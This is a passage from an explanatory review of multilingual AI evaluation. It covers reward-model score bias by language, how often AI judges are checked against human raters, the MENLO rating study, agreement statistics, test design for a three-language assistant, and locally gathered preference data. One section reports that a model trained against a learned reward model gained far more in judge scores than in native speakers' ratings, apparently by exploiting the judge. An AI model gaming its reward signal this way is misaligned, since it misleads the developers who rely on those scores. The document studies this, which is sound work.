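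They measured uncertainty with the base model behind each reward model. A language model assigns a probability to each token, given the tokens before it. The uncertainty of an answer is the sum of the negative logarithms of these probabilities. For example, a two-token answer with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.25 has an uncertainty of 0.69 + 1.39 = 2.08. For the same set of answers, the average uncertainty under URM's base model was 9,441 in Hebrew and 3,603 in English.

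Languages with higher average uncertainty tended to receive higher scores. The rank correlation was 0.81 with all four reward models combined. For individual reward models it ranged from 0.35 to 0.67, and the lowest figure was not statistically significant. Measures of uncertainty that do not use token probabilities also correlated positively with scores.

In regressions that accounted for uncertainty, language still mattered in 15 of the 16 combinations of reward model and question type. Adding language explained between 1 and 19 percentage points more of the variation in scores, so the size of the effect depends heavily on the model and the question type.

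Finally, they compared answers within each language. If uncertainty itself raised scores, less predictable answers in, say, Polish should outscore more predictable ones. On difficult chat questions, one reward model did score less predictable answers higher in all 23 languages, but URM scored them lower in every language. Uncertainty therefore can't be a general reason for high scores, even though it helps to predict which languages receive them.

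The regressions include uncertainty and language but leave out the content, $f(x_i)$, which makes the role of uncertainty harder to judge. A longer answer has higher total uncertainty because it contains more tokens. It may also score higher, either because it is better or because the reward model rewards length. The estimate of $\beta$ therefore mixes the effects of uncertainty, quality and length. The language effect is more reliable because the same answers appear in every language.

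Uncertainty and language together explained between 1.5% and 25% of the variation. Most of the rest is expected because answers differ in quality. The analysis does not explain $b(\ell)$, the part of a language's bonus that uncertainty does not account for. It could come from the script, the preference data or something else about the language, and the regressions cannot separate these possible causes.

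### What does correcting the scores achieve?

The simplest correction subtracts each language's average bonus:

$$s'(x, \ell) = s(x, \ell) - (\mu_\ell - \mu)$$

Here $\mu_\ell$ is the average score in language $\ell$ and $\mu$ is the average across all languages. If Greek answers average two points above the overall average, every Greek answer loses two points. This has the same effect as setting a separate cut-off for each language.

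Across the 16 combinations, the average gap in acceptance rates fell from 33.4 to 11.6 points. The mean reduction per combination was 60.9%. The researchers calculated the corrections from the same scores they corrected, so the benefit would probably be slightly smaller on new data. They also report that the correction removed the whole difference between the languages' average scores, but subtracting the averages always does this.

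Some of the remaining gap exists because scores are more spread out in some languages than in others. After correction, their standard deviation was 5.92 in English and 4.69 in Persian. If the scores followed a bell curve, a cut-off five points above the average would let through 20% of English answers and 14% of Persian ones. Rescaling the scores as well as shifting them would remove this difference.

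About 19% of the variation in corrected scores came from particular answers that scored unusually high or low in particular languages. Shifting or rescaling all of a language's scores cannot fix this. These differences can also change which of two answers ranks first, so they affect best-of-n selection as well as cut-offs.

The correction also has to be estimated from the same content in every language. Estimating it from users' ordinary conversations could hide a real problem. If a model's Hindi answers were truly worse than its English ones, lower Hindi scores would be accurate, and raising them to the overall average would make the two look equally good. Such corrections can also fail on text that mixes languages, because they depend on identifying the language first.

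### How often do researchers check their judges?

Comparing AI judges with human judges in each language would reveal many of these faults. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) reviewed how often researchers make this comparison. Its search of a large archive of language-technology papers found 33 that focused on multilingual or lower-resource settings and used AI models to evaluate text.

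In 23 of the 33, researchers compared the judge with human judgements or known correct answers in at least one language. The survey's detailed table shows how far those checks went:

| Check against people or known answers | Papers |
|---|---|
| In every language the judge graded | 15 |
| In some of the languages | 3 |
| In English only | 2 |
| Languages not specified | 3 |
| None, only the judge's consistency with itself | 2 |
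| None at all | 8 |

Fewer than half of the papers therefore report a check in every language. The survey's own table does not support its conclusion that validation still happens mostly in English only. The survey also argues that researchers often skip lower-resource languages, and some do. One paper, for example, used GPT-4o as the only judge of Nepali text without comparing its judgements with those of Nepali speakers. But missing checks are a general problem. Of the 19 papers that included a lower-resource language, 10 checked every language, compared with 5 of the other 14.

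The true rate of checking is probably lower. The search matched terms such as "judge" and "multilingual" in titles and abstracts, so it favoured papers by researchers who paid attention to the method. Many other researchers use an AI judge only to produce a results table.

Using similar judges adds to the risk. Of the 33 papers, 26 used models from OpenAI's GPT family as judges, and 15 used judges from only one model family. If GPT models all tend to score Bengali answers too high, comparing two of them won't reveal it.

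One of the papers, on ten Indian languages, also suggests that it is safer to have an AI judge choose between answers than grade them one at a time. GPT-4 agreed with people more when it chose between two answers (average kappa 0.49) than when it graded single answers (average kappa 0.31).

### Does greater consistency bring greater accuracy?

A judge can be consistently wrong, so a remedy has to improve accuracy as well as consistency. The best evidence of improvement in both comes from *When Languages Disagree* (Fu and Lu, 2026), which uses disagreement between languages as a sign that a judge should reassess its verdict.

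The SEMJ method has the judge translate a question and answer into other languages. The judge then evaluates four versions separately and gives reasons for each verdict. If fewer than 80% of the pairs of verdicts match, the judge receives all the verdicts and reasons and tries again, for up to three rounds. If one of the four verdicts differs from the rest, only half of the pairs match, so the judge stops early only when all four verdicts agree.

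Fu and Lu tested SEMJ on questions with known answers, and made half of the candidate answers wrong:

| Judge and test | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Kappa before | Kappa after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B, ambiguous pronouns | 67.0% | 72.9% | 0.22 | 0.39 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, reading comprehension | 62.5% | 63.9% | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| GPT-4.1, story endings | 94.6% | 96.9% | 0.29 | 0.36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, story endings | 92.5% | 95.2% | 0.44 | 0.54 |

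Accuracy and kappa rose together in these tests, but the stronger judges' kappas are too low to be measures of agreement between verdicts. If GPT-4.1 is wrong 5.4% of the time, its verdicts in two languages can differ on at most 10.8% of items on average. If half the answers are wrong, kappa should then be about 0.78 or higher, but the published figure is 0.29. That figure may instead measure agreement about which items the judge got right, or the judge may not have seen the same candidate answer in every language. The gains in accuracy are more reliable because they do not depend on kappa.

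When Fu and Lu allowed more than three rounds, the verdicts kept converging but accuracy fell, presumably because the judge had started to abandon correct minority verdicts. SEMJ also takes a lot of computation, since a single answer can require a dozen judgements as well as the translations.

Taking a majority vote across languages is cheaper but can make verdicts less accurate. On the pronoun test, it cut Qwen's accuracy from 67.0% to 50.4%, about what guessing would achieve. In their earlier study, Fu and Liu instead combined the votes of three different models. Voting looked helpful because they compared it with the least consistent of the three. It was more consistent than the most consistent model in only two of ten tests, and they did not report how accurate the combined votes were.

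Fu and Liu also found that GPT-4o graded more consistently when it had to explain its grades. On questions about a passage, kappa rose from 0.25 to 0.32. But the grades became slightly less accurate. Every answer deserved a 5, and the average grade fell from 4.66 to 4.57.

Other changes to the instructions have unpredictable effects. In *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge*, Mehrabi, Aliannejadi and Siro (2026) tried nine ways of prompting four open models from 2024 and 2025, and collected over a million scores in 27 languages. The choice of judge explained 8.7% of the variation in scores and the choice of prompt 1.2%. The combination of the two explained a further 5.6%, so a prompt that raised one judge's scores could lower another's.

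Writing the instructions in the language of the answer raised the average score Gemma 3 gave by 0.83 points and lowered the average Aya Expanse gave by 0.32. Most of the answers were human-written references, so a higher score was usually more accurate. But Gemma's gain may not come from the language itself, because its scores with the basic English prompt were unusually low and other prompts also raised them to the other judges' range. Liu and colleagues found no clear benefit from translating Jev's instructions, which changed its accuracy on exam questions from 89.4% to 89.2%.

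Mehrabi and colleagues also compared the judges' scores with human ratings of translations and summaries. The best prompt overall gave the judge a role, such as an expert evaluator in the relevant language, and reached an average correlation of 0.48 with the human ratings. Which prompts raised scores for translations was only moderately consistent across judges for languages with plenty of text (average rank correlation 0.46), and hardly consistent at all for lower-resource ones (0.04). A prompt that works well in English therefore needs to be tested again in Yoruba, using the judge that will do the grading.

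A developer can also leave the judge unchanged and act only on its more confident verdicts. Liu and colleagues sent GPT-6.1 the tenth of exam verdicts that Jev was least confident about, which raised accuracy from 89.6% to 92.7%. Keeping only the verdicts that Jev was at least 95% confident in raised accuracy to 99.2%, but left 28% of them. Both results pool all the languages. If Jev is less confident in the languages where it makes more mistakes, a strict threshold would discard most of its verdicts in Yoruba while keeping many more in English.

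## How can answer quality be tested fairly across languages?

Even an unbiased judge would give misleading results if the test questions favoured one country or were too few to tell two models apart. A fair test also depends on where the prompts come from, who rates the answers and which scores people compare.

### Where should the prompts come from?

Test designers can translate English prompts, localise them, or ask people in each country to write their own. The table shows what might happen to an English prompt about Thanksgiving in a Japanese test:

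| | Translated | Localised | Written locally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented Japanese prompt | What should I bring to a Thanksgiving dinner? | What should I bring when I visit relatives at New Year? | How much New Year's money should I give a nephew who has just started secondary school? |
| Can reveal | Weak Japanese | Weak Japanese, and ignorance of customs that have an English counterpart | Failures on questions that English speakers seldom ask |
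| Comparison across languages | Closest to like for like | Rough, because the difficulty may change | Very limited |
| Main cost | Translating and checking | People who know both cultures | Local writers, and separate grading guides or answer keys |

Most public tests of multilingual writing use translated prompts, according to *Déjà Vu*, a survey by Kreutzer, Briakou and colleagues (2025). They argue that developers should borrow methods from machine translation, where researchers have spent decades learning how to compare systems across languages.

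To see how translation affects a comparison between models, Kreutzer and colleagues took prompts that people had written in Arabic, Chinese, English, Portuguese and Turkish, 250 in each, and machine-translated them into another language and back. Two models from 2024, Aya Expanse 8B and Gemma 2 9B, answered both versions, and GPT-4o compared their answers. Aya's share of wins was 18 percentage points higher than Gemma's on the original prompts and an average of 32 points higher on the translated ones.

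Their detailed averages show that the effect depended heavily on the translator:

| Translator | Estimated translation quality (out of 100) | Increase in Aya's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Google Translate | 93.7 | 2 points |
| Command A | 92.8 | 5 points |
| Aya Expanse 32B | 90.6 | 14 points |
| NLLB | 90.0 | 6 points |

The 32-point lead therefore seems to come from one translator, Aya Expanse 32B, which is a larger model from the same family as the winning model. Poor translation can't fully explain this, since NLLB's translations were slightly worse and had less than half the effect. Kreutzer and colleagues suspect that Aya Expanse 8B handles the quirks of translated text better because it was trained on more of that text. A test designer who has to translate prompts should avoid translators related to the models being tested, and have people correct the translations.

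Localisation removes the most obviously foreign content. For *OMGEval*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 translate about 800 English questions into Chinese, Russian, French, Spanish and Arabic. For each language, two annotators and a reviewer with master's degrees in its linguistics corrected the translations and adapted cultural references. In Chinese, "Who is Larry Page?" became a question about Ma Huateng, a founder of the technology company Tencent. Hawaii became Sanya because a beach resort could play the same part in the question, while a famous mountain could not.

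The share of questions that needed such changes ranged from 23% in Russian to 29% in Chinese, close to the 28% of MMLU questions that Singh and colleagues' annotators marked as culturally sensitive.

Localised questions still reflect the interests behind the English originals. They may also differ in difficulty, because a model's training data may contain far more about Larry Page than about Ma Huateng. OMGEval has only one Spanish version, so its annotators had to choose which Spanish-speaking countries' festivals and celebrities to include.

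Its early results show how hard such scores are to interpret. GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 in 54.2% of comparisons on all the Spanish questions but only 47.2% on the localised ones. In Chinese, GPT-4 won 58.3% of comparisons on all the questions and 62.8% on the localised ones. With about 200 localised questions per language, the margin of error is seven points. The localised questions also contain little coding or mathematics, so the two sets test different skills.

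Prompts by local writers don't start from English, but they are rarer and cost more. Whitehouse and colleagues acknowledge that such prompts would better reflect how people express themselves in each language. For MENLO, they instead localised shared templates and spent their resources on having native speakers rate the answers.

### How MENLO works

MENLO's prompts started as English templates with gaps for a nationality, country or holiday. One is a question about which tasks a guest might help with as a host family prepares for a local holiday, and what those tasks symbolise. Native speakers translated the templates and filled the gaps with suitable local details, producing 6,423 prompts in 47 language varieties. Models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick, wrote two answers to each prompt.

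Each prompt tests one of four qualities:

- Fluency: whether the answer is as clear, coherent and grammatical as an expert native speaker's.
- Tone: whether it is helpful, insightful, engaging and fair.
- Localised tone: whether its expressions, humour and level of politeness suit the place.
- Localised factuality: whether it is correct, complete and grounded in local circumstances.

At least three local raters graded every pair of answers from 1 (major failure) to 5 (excellent), and the project collected 81,014 annotations. Written rubrics describe what each grade means. The rubric for local facts penalises answers that explain basic local knowledge to local people, a fault that a multiple-choice exam would not detect.

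The researchers developed the rubrics from a pilot in which they rated answers in five languages they spoke and struggled to agree about localised tone. After they rewrote the prompts and guidelines, the share of ratings within one grade of each other rose from 75% to 84% across the five languages, although in Italian it fell from 79% to 71%.

Before starting, raters had to score at least 80% on practice tests with English examples that the researchers had already graded. This filters out careless raters, but raters also learn the researchers' standards from the tests. High agreement afterwards is partly a result of people in 47 places learning the same rules, so it is weaker evidence that they would have agreed without those rules.

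Grading one quality at a time can also produce odd preferences. One Danish prompt is about reading tiny writing on one's wrist during an exam. For tone, the answer that refused to help with cheating scored 2, while the one that gave tips scored 4. The rubric rewards answers that don't preach, which may explain the grades, but few developers would want to train a reward model on that pair.

### What does an alpha of 0.84 mean?

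Whitehouse and colleagues report an average Krippendorff's alpha of 0.84. This agreement coefficient compares two kinds of disagreement:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Here $D_o$ is the average disagreement between ratings of the same answer, and $D_e$ is the average disagreement between any two ratings in the whole set, whichever answers they belong to. For grades, researchers often measure disagreement as the squared difference, so a gap of two grades counts four times as much as a gap of one. As with Fleiss' kappa, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance.

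Suppose two raters grade four answers in each of two invented sets:

| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Answer 4 | $D_o$ | $D_e$ | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed answers | 5 and 5 | 4 and 5 | 2 and 2 | 1 and 2 | 0.5 | 5.57 | 0.91 |
| Good answers | 5 and 5 | 4 and 5 | 4 and 4 | 5 and 4 | 0.5 | 0.57 | 0.13 |

In both sets, the raters agree exactly on two answers and differ by one grade on the other two. Alpha is much lower in the second set because the answers are so similar that a one-grade difference is as large as most differences between answers. Alpha can differ between languages for the same reason. In MENLO, alpha for fluency was 0.84 in Swahili and 0.73 in Australian English. The Swahili raters may have been more consistent, or the Swahili answers may have varied more in quality.

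Other figures suggest that MENLO's raters disagreed more than an alpha of 0.84 implies. Across all 47 varieties, only 80% of pairs of ratings for the same answer were within one grade. The other 20% differed by at least two grades, so $D_o$ must be at least 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 if disagreement is measured by squared differences. The published standard deviation of the ratings is 1.2, so $D_e$ would be about 2 × 1.2² = 2.9, and alpha could be no higher than about 0.72. A measure other than squared differences might explain the gap.

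The coefficient is also high for weak graders. When GPT-4.1 graded answers one at a time, it matched the human grade exactly only 38% of the time, yet its alpha with people was 0.84 too. Llama 3.1 8B matched 31% of the grades and had an alpha of 0.79. MENLO's alpha is therefore poor evidence of near-perfect agreement, and the share of matching grades is easier to interpret.

Alpha can be far lower on less controlled data. Kreutzer and colleagues compared four AI judges with users' votes in 18 languages on Chatbot Arena, where people write their own questions and vote without a rubric. Alpha ranged from 0.20 to 0.28, and no single judge was best in every language.

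### Judges do better with two answers side by side

Whitehouse and colleagues tested eight models as judges on 1,766 pairs of answers. The judges graded each answer, and the researchers worked out from the grades whether the judge preferred the first answer, preferred the second or rated them equal. Preference accuracy is how often this matched the human result, so random guessing among the three outcomes would score 33%. These are GPT-4.1's results:

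| Quality | Answers graded one at a time | Answers graded side by side |
|---|---|---|
| Tone | 55.6% | 69.1% |
| Localised tone | 48.1% | 65.8% |
| Fluency | 34.9% | 60.3% |
| Localised factuality | 26.4% | 37.8% |
| All | 41.7% | 59.2% |

All eight judges improved by at least ten points when they were given both answers together. The second answer gives the judge something to measure the first against. A judge that grades answers separately can easily give both a 4, which counts as a tie even if one is clearly better. Showing GPT-4.1 three graded examples helped much less, raising its accuracy on single answers to 44.0%.

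Local facts were the hardest for every judge. Comparing two answers doesn't help much if the judge can't identify which claim about a local holiday is true. Whitehouse and colleagues suggest giving judges access to search, but for now a test of local facts needs people who can check them.

The researchers also trained a small judge, Qwen3 4B, by reinforcement learning on the human grades. Its preference accuracy was 57.1% before training. Training on all the varieties raised this to 60.0%, while training only on English lowered it to 56.5%.

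That drop is well within the margin of error. English accounts for only four of the 47 varieties, so the English-only judge probably saw less than a tenth as many examples. The experiment shows that a little English data was not enough, but not how well a large amount would work. English training raised accuracy on general tone from 66.8% to 68.8% and lowered it on localised tone from 60.5% to 57.4%. This fits the idea that local standards transfer poorly, although these changes could also be due to chance.

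### Do judges reward a caricature of native style?

The next experiment used the trained Qwen judge as a reward model. It scored answers from another copy of Qwen3 4B during reinforcement learning, on every quality except local factuality. A different trained judge, based on Llama 4 Scout, then compared the model's answers before and after training. Native speakers did the same in ten of the varieties, including German, Thai and Brazilian Portuguese:

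| Rater, same ten varieties | Average grade before | Average grade after | Gain | New answer better | New answer worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 judge | 3.36 | 4.22 | 0.86 | 70% | 10% |
| People | 3.31 | 3.67 | 0.36 | 56% | 35% |

People agreed that the answers had improved, but their ratings showed less than half the gain that the judge's did. They rated the new answer worse in about a third of cases, compared with a tenth for the judge. A developer who relied on the judge would greatly overestimate the improvement and miss most of the cases where training had made the answer worse.

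Whitehouse and colleagues suggest that judges may favour "a stylistic caricature of native-like quality". An Australian answer full of "mate" and "no worries" might impress a judge that looks for local expressions but seem ridiculous to an Australian reader. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it. If caricature were the main cause, we might expect judges' scores to rise most for localised tone. Scores rose more for general tone (1.04 points) than for localised tone or fluency (0.89 each).

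Another possible cause is that the reward model and the Llama judge share blind spots, because they learned from the same human grades and rubrics. Answer length may matter too, since the researchers had to change a training setting to stop answers from becoming excessively long. It would help to separate these explanations if native speakers marked overdone expressions and if researchers compared the gains in human and judge scores for each quality.

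### A correct ranking can hide wrong verdicts

Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 Multilingual Instruction Shared Task*, compared human and automatic evaluation on a larger set of models. The task covers 30 languages and is part of an annual machine-translation conference. No outside team entered a valid system, so the organisers tested 20 popular models from 2025 and earlier.

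For open-ended writing, they created 100 English questions and had four language models localise them. Software rejected any version that differed too much from Google's translation, in case the model had answered the question instead of adapting it. It then dropped whichever remaining version least resembled Google's, though that version may sometimes have been the most thoroughly localised. Native speakers edited the final questions.

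People rated 16 models' answers to 46 of these questions in ten languages, using seven-point scales for naturalness, coherence and how well the answer followed instructions. GPT-4.1 had the highest average score, 6.13, followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro with 6.09. Every model scored lowest on naturalness, which was also where the strongest and weakest models differed most.

Thirteen of the models then judged the same answers. The best judges ranked pairs of models in the same order as people 95% of the time. The best judges matched people's ordering of individual answers to the same question, including ties, only about 57% of the time.

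Averaging explains much of the difference. Each model's overall score is the average of its grades on 460 answers. If a judge's grades are typically 1.5 points too high or too low at random, the error in the average is only about 1.5/√460, or 0.07 points. Errors that always go in the same direction don't cancel out, however many answers there are.

Sixteen models make 120 pairs, so a judge with 95% accuracy ranks about six pairs wrongly. Ten of the models scored within 0.26 points of each other, and the mistakes are probably concentrated among them. A judge with high overall accuracy can therefore still be little help in choosing between two leading models. That accuracy is even weaker evidence that the judge will work well for best-of-n, which depends on judging individual answers.

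The results for summaries of product and restaurant reviews are a similar reason for caution. GPT-4.1 gave perfect marks to almost everything several of the models wrote, yet still ranked 91% of the model pairs correctly. Kocmi and colleagues suspect that such rankings may reflect irrelevant features of the text.

In translation, people noticed two failures that the automatic ranking missed. When the task called for Egyptian Arabic, most models wrote Modern Standard Arabic, the formal variety used across the Arab world. DeepSeek V3 also did much worse in Serbian than its automatic rank suggested. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, from October 2026, finds that AI models still struggle to spot the wrong language variety. It also finds that human annotators often disagree, especially about detailed error categories and lower-resource languages, so a few human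 ratings are not a reliable standard either.

### Can task success replace judges?

Song, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *MuG-Eval*, avoid judges by giving two copies of a model a task that they can complete only by communicating in the target language. There are three tasks:

- Easy Twenty Questions: one copy knows a secret word, and the other has to pick it out of 100 candidates by asking up to 20 yes-or-no questions.
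- MCQ Conversation: one copy reads a passage, and the other asks up to ten yes-or-no questions about it to answer a multiple-choice question.
- Code Reconstruction: one copy describes a short program in words, and the other rewrites the program from the description.

Software can check a model's final answer or run the program it wrote, and confirm that the text is in the right language. This method needs no native speakers, which makes it attractive for lower-resource languages. In a test that required finding a secret word, GPT-4o succeeded 76% of the time in English but 45% of the time across ten lower-resource languages.

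Results from eight models in 30 languages had correlations above 0.75 with results from three existing tests, including Global-MMLU. Some correlation is inevitable, because large models outperform small ones on most tests and almost every model does better in English than in Yoruba.

Success shows that the message was understood, but not that it was well expressed. Song and colleagues acknowledge that a bare, functional description scores the same as an elegant one, and that the method measures neither naturalness nor cultural fit. A copy of the same model may also understand phrasing that would puzzle a native speaker. In the two question games, the answering copy says only "yes", "no" or "maybe", in English, so these games test only the questioner's writing.

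Chollampatt, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-lingual Evaluation of Multilingual Text Generation*, also use no local raters. They translate each input into English, have a strong model write an English answer, and measure how closely the answer in the other language matches it. This makes sense for news summaries, where the article determines what is correct. For questions about manners, it would treat the English answer as the standard everywhere, which is an assumption the test should check.

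### A test for one product in three languages

Suppose a company offers a household-advice assistant in British English, Mexican Spanish and Kenyan Swahili, and wants to decide whether to replace its current model with a new one. The following design applies the lessons above, though the exact numbers are a matter of judgement.

Each language gets 1,500 prompts. Five hundred are shared questions with no local content, such as how to remove a wine stain. Native speakers translate these or correct the translations. Another 250 come from common templates with local details filled in, as in MENLO. The remaining 750 come from local writers or, with permission, from real users. If the new model does badly in Swahili only on this last group, weak Swahili is unlikely to be the main problem.

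The number of prompts needed to compare two models depends on how close they are in quality. Most of the test sets that Kreutzer and colleagues surveyed have fewer than 500 prompts per language, which can be plenty or far too few. When they compared Aya Expanse 8B with Qwen2.5 7B, a few Hebrew prompts were enough to show a significant difference, but 300 Chinese prompts were not. Machine-translation researchers use about 1,500 texts to tell similarly good systems apart.

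A short calculation gives a similar figure. If the better model wins a share $p$ of the comparisons that don't end in a tie, the number of such comparisons needed is roughly

$$n = \left(\frac{2.39 \times 0.5 + 0.84\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{p - 0.5}\right)^2$$

The 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The 2.39 keeps the chance of any false alarm across the three languages to about 5%. A test in one language would use 1.96, but each extra language adds another chance of finding a difference that isn't real. Ties use up prompts too. In Chatbot Arena's 2024 data, 27% to 43% of comparisons ended in a tie, depending on the language, so the last column assumes that 30% are ties.

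| True win rate, leaving out ties | Untied comparisons needed | Prompts needed per language |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 260 | 370 |
| 55% | 1,040 | 1,500 |
| 53% | 2,900 | 4,150 |

With 1,500 prompts, the company can reliably detect a win rate of 55% or higher in each language. With only the 750 locally written prompts, it can reliably detect a win rate of about 57% or higher, so it might miss a smaller difference on local questions.

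The raters should live in Britain, Mexico and Kenya, use the language daily, and vary in age, region and education. They compare the two models' answers side by side, in random order and without knowing which model wrote which. Their instructions and practice examples should be in the language they are rating, and local people should set the reference grades. Raters also need time to look up local facts.

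In each language, 1,300 prompts can get one rating each and another 200 can get ratings from five people each, for a total of 2,300 judgements. Spreading most of the judgements over different prompts makes the win rate more precise than collecting several opinions on fewer prompts. The 200 prompts with five ratings show how much people disagree.

The company should report how often raters gave identical verdicts, as well as alpha. If agreement is low, someone should read the disputed answers before discarding any ratings. Raters may have misunderstood the instructions, or the two answers may be almost equally good. Kenyans may also disagree about how to handle a mother-in-law, in which case training raters more strictly would hide a real difference of opinion.

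The company can use an AI judge to test more prompts once it has compared the judge's verdicts with the human ones, separately for each language and type of prompt. People should still check any gain measured with the judge.

**Comparisons across languages.** Some of the results mean the same thing in all three languages, while others make sense only within one:

| Result | Can the company compare it across languages? |
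|---|---|
| Which model people prefer | Yes, but small differences in win rate may reflect different raters or prompts |
| Correct answers to the shared factual questions | Yes, if the translations and answer keys are sound |
| Average grades from people | No, because people in different places may use the scale differently |
| Average scores from an AI judge or reward model | No, because the same answer can score higher in one language than another |
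| Results on locally written prompts | Only to see which model wins, because the questions differ |
| Alpha | No, unless the answers vary equally in quality |

These figures don't show whether the Swahili assistant is good enough to offer, since the better of two models may still be poor. To find out, the company could have competent local writers answer a sample of the prompts and include their answers in the blind comparisons. It could also have local experts count serious errors, such as a wrong emergency number or unsafe advice about a gas cooker.

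The company should then decide separately for each language. If the new model wins 58% of untied comparisons in English, 56% in Spanish and 44% in Swahili, its average is about 53%. Switching everywhere based on that average would give Swahili speakers a worse assistant.

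## Which training data can be reused across languages, and which must be gathered locally?

If the tests show that the Swahili assistant gives poor advice about local customs, its developer could translate more English judgements, adapt English prompts to Kenya, or pay Kenyans to judge answers. Experiments that varied the training data suggest that even several hundred local judgements can help, but they add little if the model knows almost nothing about the place.

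### What do local judgements add?

Guo, Naous and colleagues (2025), in *CARE*, collected native speakers' ratings of answers to 3,490 questions in Chinese, Arabic and Japanese, such as whether people in China may address their elders by first name. Existing datasets contained few such questions. In the Arabic part of Aya, a large human-written collection, only 457 of 14,210 examples were about culture. Native speakers who had lived abroad therefore wrote about 650 more, using social media posts about culture shock for ideas.

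Nine models answered each question, and two Chinese, two Arab and five Japanese annotators rated the answers from 1 to 10. A second group re-rated a sample, and agreement was high (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.84 to 0.92), partly because the researchers had left out controversial topics.

They paired the highest- and lowest-rated answers to each question, which gave about 1,500 training pairs in Chinese, 640 in Arabic and 760 in Japanese. They then trained four models from 2024 by direct preference optimisation. GPT-4o graded the models' answers to 150 other questions per language against human-written ones:

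| Model | Chinese, before and after | Arabic, before and after | Japanese, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 7.29, 7.61 | 4.62, 5.06 | 3.78, 3.98 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 6.49, 6.90 | 5.33, 5.85 | 5.09, 5.28 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.78, 4.89 | 3.30, 3.87 | 2.63, 3.11 |
| Mistral 7B | 3.53, 3.61 | 2.11, 2.39 | 2.34, 2.35 |

Every score rose, though the smallest gains could be due to chance. In Chinese, a quarter of the pairs (fewer than 400) was enough to improve scores, and they kept rising with more. Llama's scores on general exams in English and the three other languages barely changed, apart from a gain of 1.4 points in Japanese. The exams were mostly multiple-choice, so they would not show a decline in writing.

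Guo and colleagues conclude that models with more cultural knowledge benefit more from this training. Mistral fits that pattern, but Llama does not, because it started far behind Qwen and Gemma in all three languages and still gained the most in each.

Versions of the same models with extra training on Japanese text provide better evidence that prior knowledge matters. The extra training raised Llama's Japanese score from 2.63 to 5.69, while CARE's judgements alone raised it only to 3.11 and both together raised it to 6.01. A developer whose model has little knowledge of Japan should therefore probably start with Japanese text, because preference pairs mostly train a model to choose among answers it can already produce.

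### Would translated English judgements have done as well?

The same experiment included an existing machine translation of UltraFeedback, a set of English preference pairs judged by GPT-4. Averaged over the four models, CARE raised Chinese scores by 0.48 points and the translated pairs raised them by 0.08. In Arabic the gains were closer, at 0.45 and 0.34, but the translated set had about three times as many pairs.

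Using native annotators is not enough if the questions are general. Training on about 1,100 Chinese pairs from HelpSteer3, which native speakers had also judged, lowered the Chinese score of three of the four models. CARE has an unfair advantage in these comparisons because its training and test questions came from the same sources.

### When English sources know more about local customs

Local people do not always write down what they all know. Chinese annotators could immediately answer 96% of the questions about social norms and all of those about everyday knowledge, but Google searches in Chinese often returned pages that answered them poorly. English searches gave better results for norms and everyday knowledge in the three cultures, while local-language searches were better for proverbs, opinions and specific cultural items.

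One question was whether the time on a Chinese cinema ticket is when the trailers start or when the film starts. Guo and colleagues suggest that locals seldom explain such things, whereas foreigners ask about them. The choice of questions may exaggerate the pattern, because many came from English-language collections or posts about culture shock and so concern things that outsiders notice.

English descriptions can still provide a first draft for local people to correct. *Aligning Cultural Behaviors in Arabic Language Models via Preferences* (Liang, Orel and colleagues, 2026) describes ArabPref, a dataset built this way for 22 Arab countries. The researchers had Gemini 2.5 Flash write pairs of preferred and discouraged behaviour based on English-language travel blogs, embassy advice and an existing database. Forty annotators, nearly all living in their home countries, rejected about 15% of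 the English candidates they reviewed. The human checks covered the test data, so the training pairs may contain a similar share of errors.

### Is it enough to adapt the prompts?

Rewriting prompts is cheaper than collecting new judgements. In *The Art of Asking*, Mora, Aryabumi and colleagues (2025) machine-translated real users' English prompts into 12 European languages, about 10,000 per language. They then used Gemma 3 27B to make the translations sound natural, and to adapt those natural versions to local culture. For example, a German question comparing Thai ginger with "normal" ginger became one about the ginger usually sold in local shops. Gemma also produced a separate, more difficult version of the prompts.

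Gemma also answered every prompt, and the researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on each set of prompts and answers. They tested the models on 200 culturally neutral and 200 culturally sensitive questions per language from Global-MMLU:

| Training prompts | Neutral questions | Sensitive questions |
|---|---|---|
| Translated | 67.7% | 60.5% |
| Made natural | 67.6% | 63.5% |
| Culturally adapted | 70.0% | 67.0% |
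| Made more difficult | 70.8% | 66.6% |

Cultural adaptation raised the score on sensitive questions by 6.5 points and on neutral ones by 2.3. Mora and colleagues take this as evidence that local content helps with cultural knowledge. But harder prompts without cultural adaptation raised the score on sensitive questions by almost as much.

These scores cover only English, German and Spanish, and the team did not adapt any English prompts. On the wider Global-MMLU test, cultural adaptation nevertheless raised accuracy by 6.0 points in English, 5.7 in German and 6.1 in Spanish. It also raised mathematics scores by about ten points across eight languages. The adapted prompts therefore seem to have been better training material in general. Since most of the sensitive questions are about the United States, even a real gain on them would be weak evidence of better knowledge of Germany or Spain.

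The experiment supports rewriting translated prompts before training on them. It cannot show whether English judgements remain valid after adaptation, because the training used no preference pairs.

### Native judgements on ordinary questions

Two other collections contain judgements that people made in their own languages, mostly on general tasks.

Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) released *HelpSteer3-Preference*, a set of 40,476 preference pairs, of which 8,063 are in 13 languages other than English. Chinese accounts for 30% of the non-English pairs and Indonesian for 2%. The prompts came from conversations that ChatGPT users had shared by April 2023. Fluent speakers compared answers from two models and briefly explained their choices in English.

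The researchers collected three to five judgements per pair, kept the three that agreed most, and discarded pairs on which even those three differed widely. The published agreement for the multilingual pairs, a weighted Cohen's kappa of 0.857, covers only the judgements that remained, so it is poor evidence of how often speakers of these languages agree.

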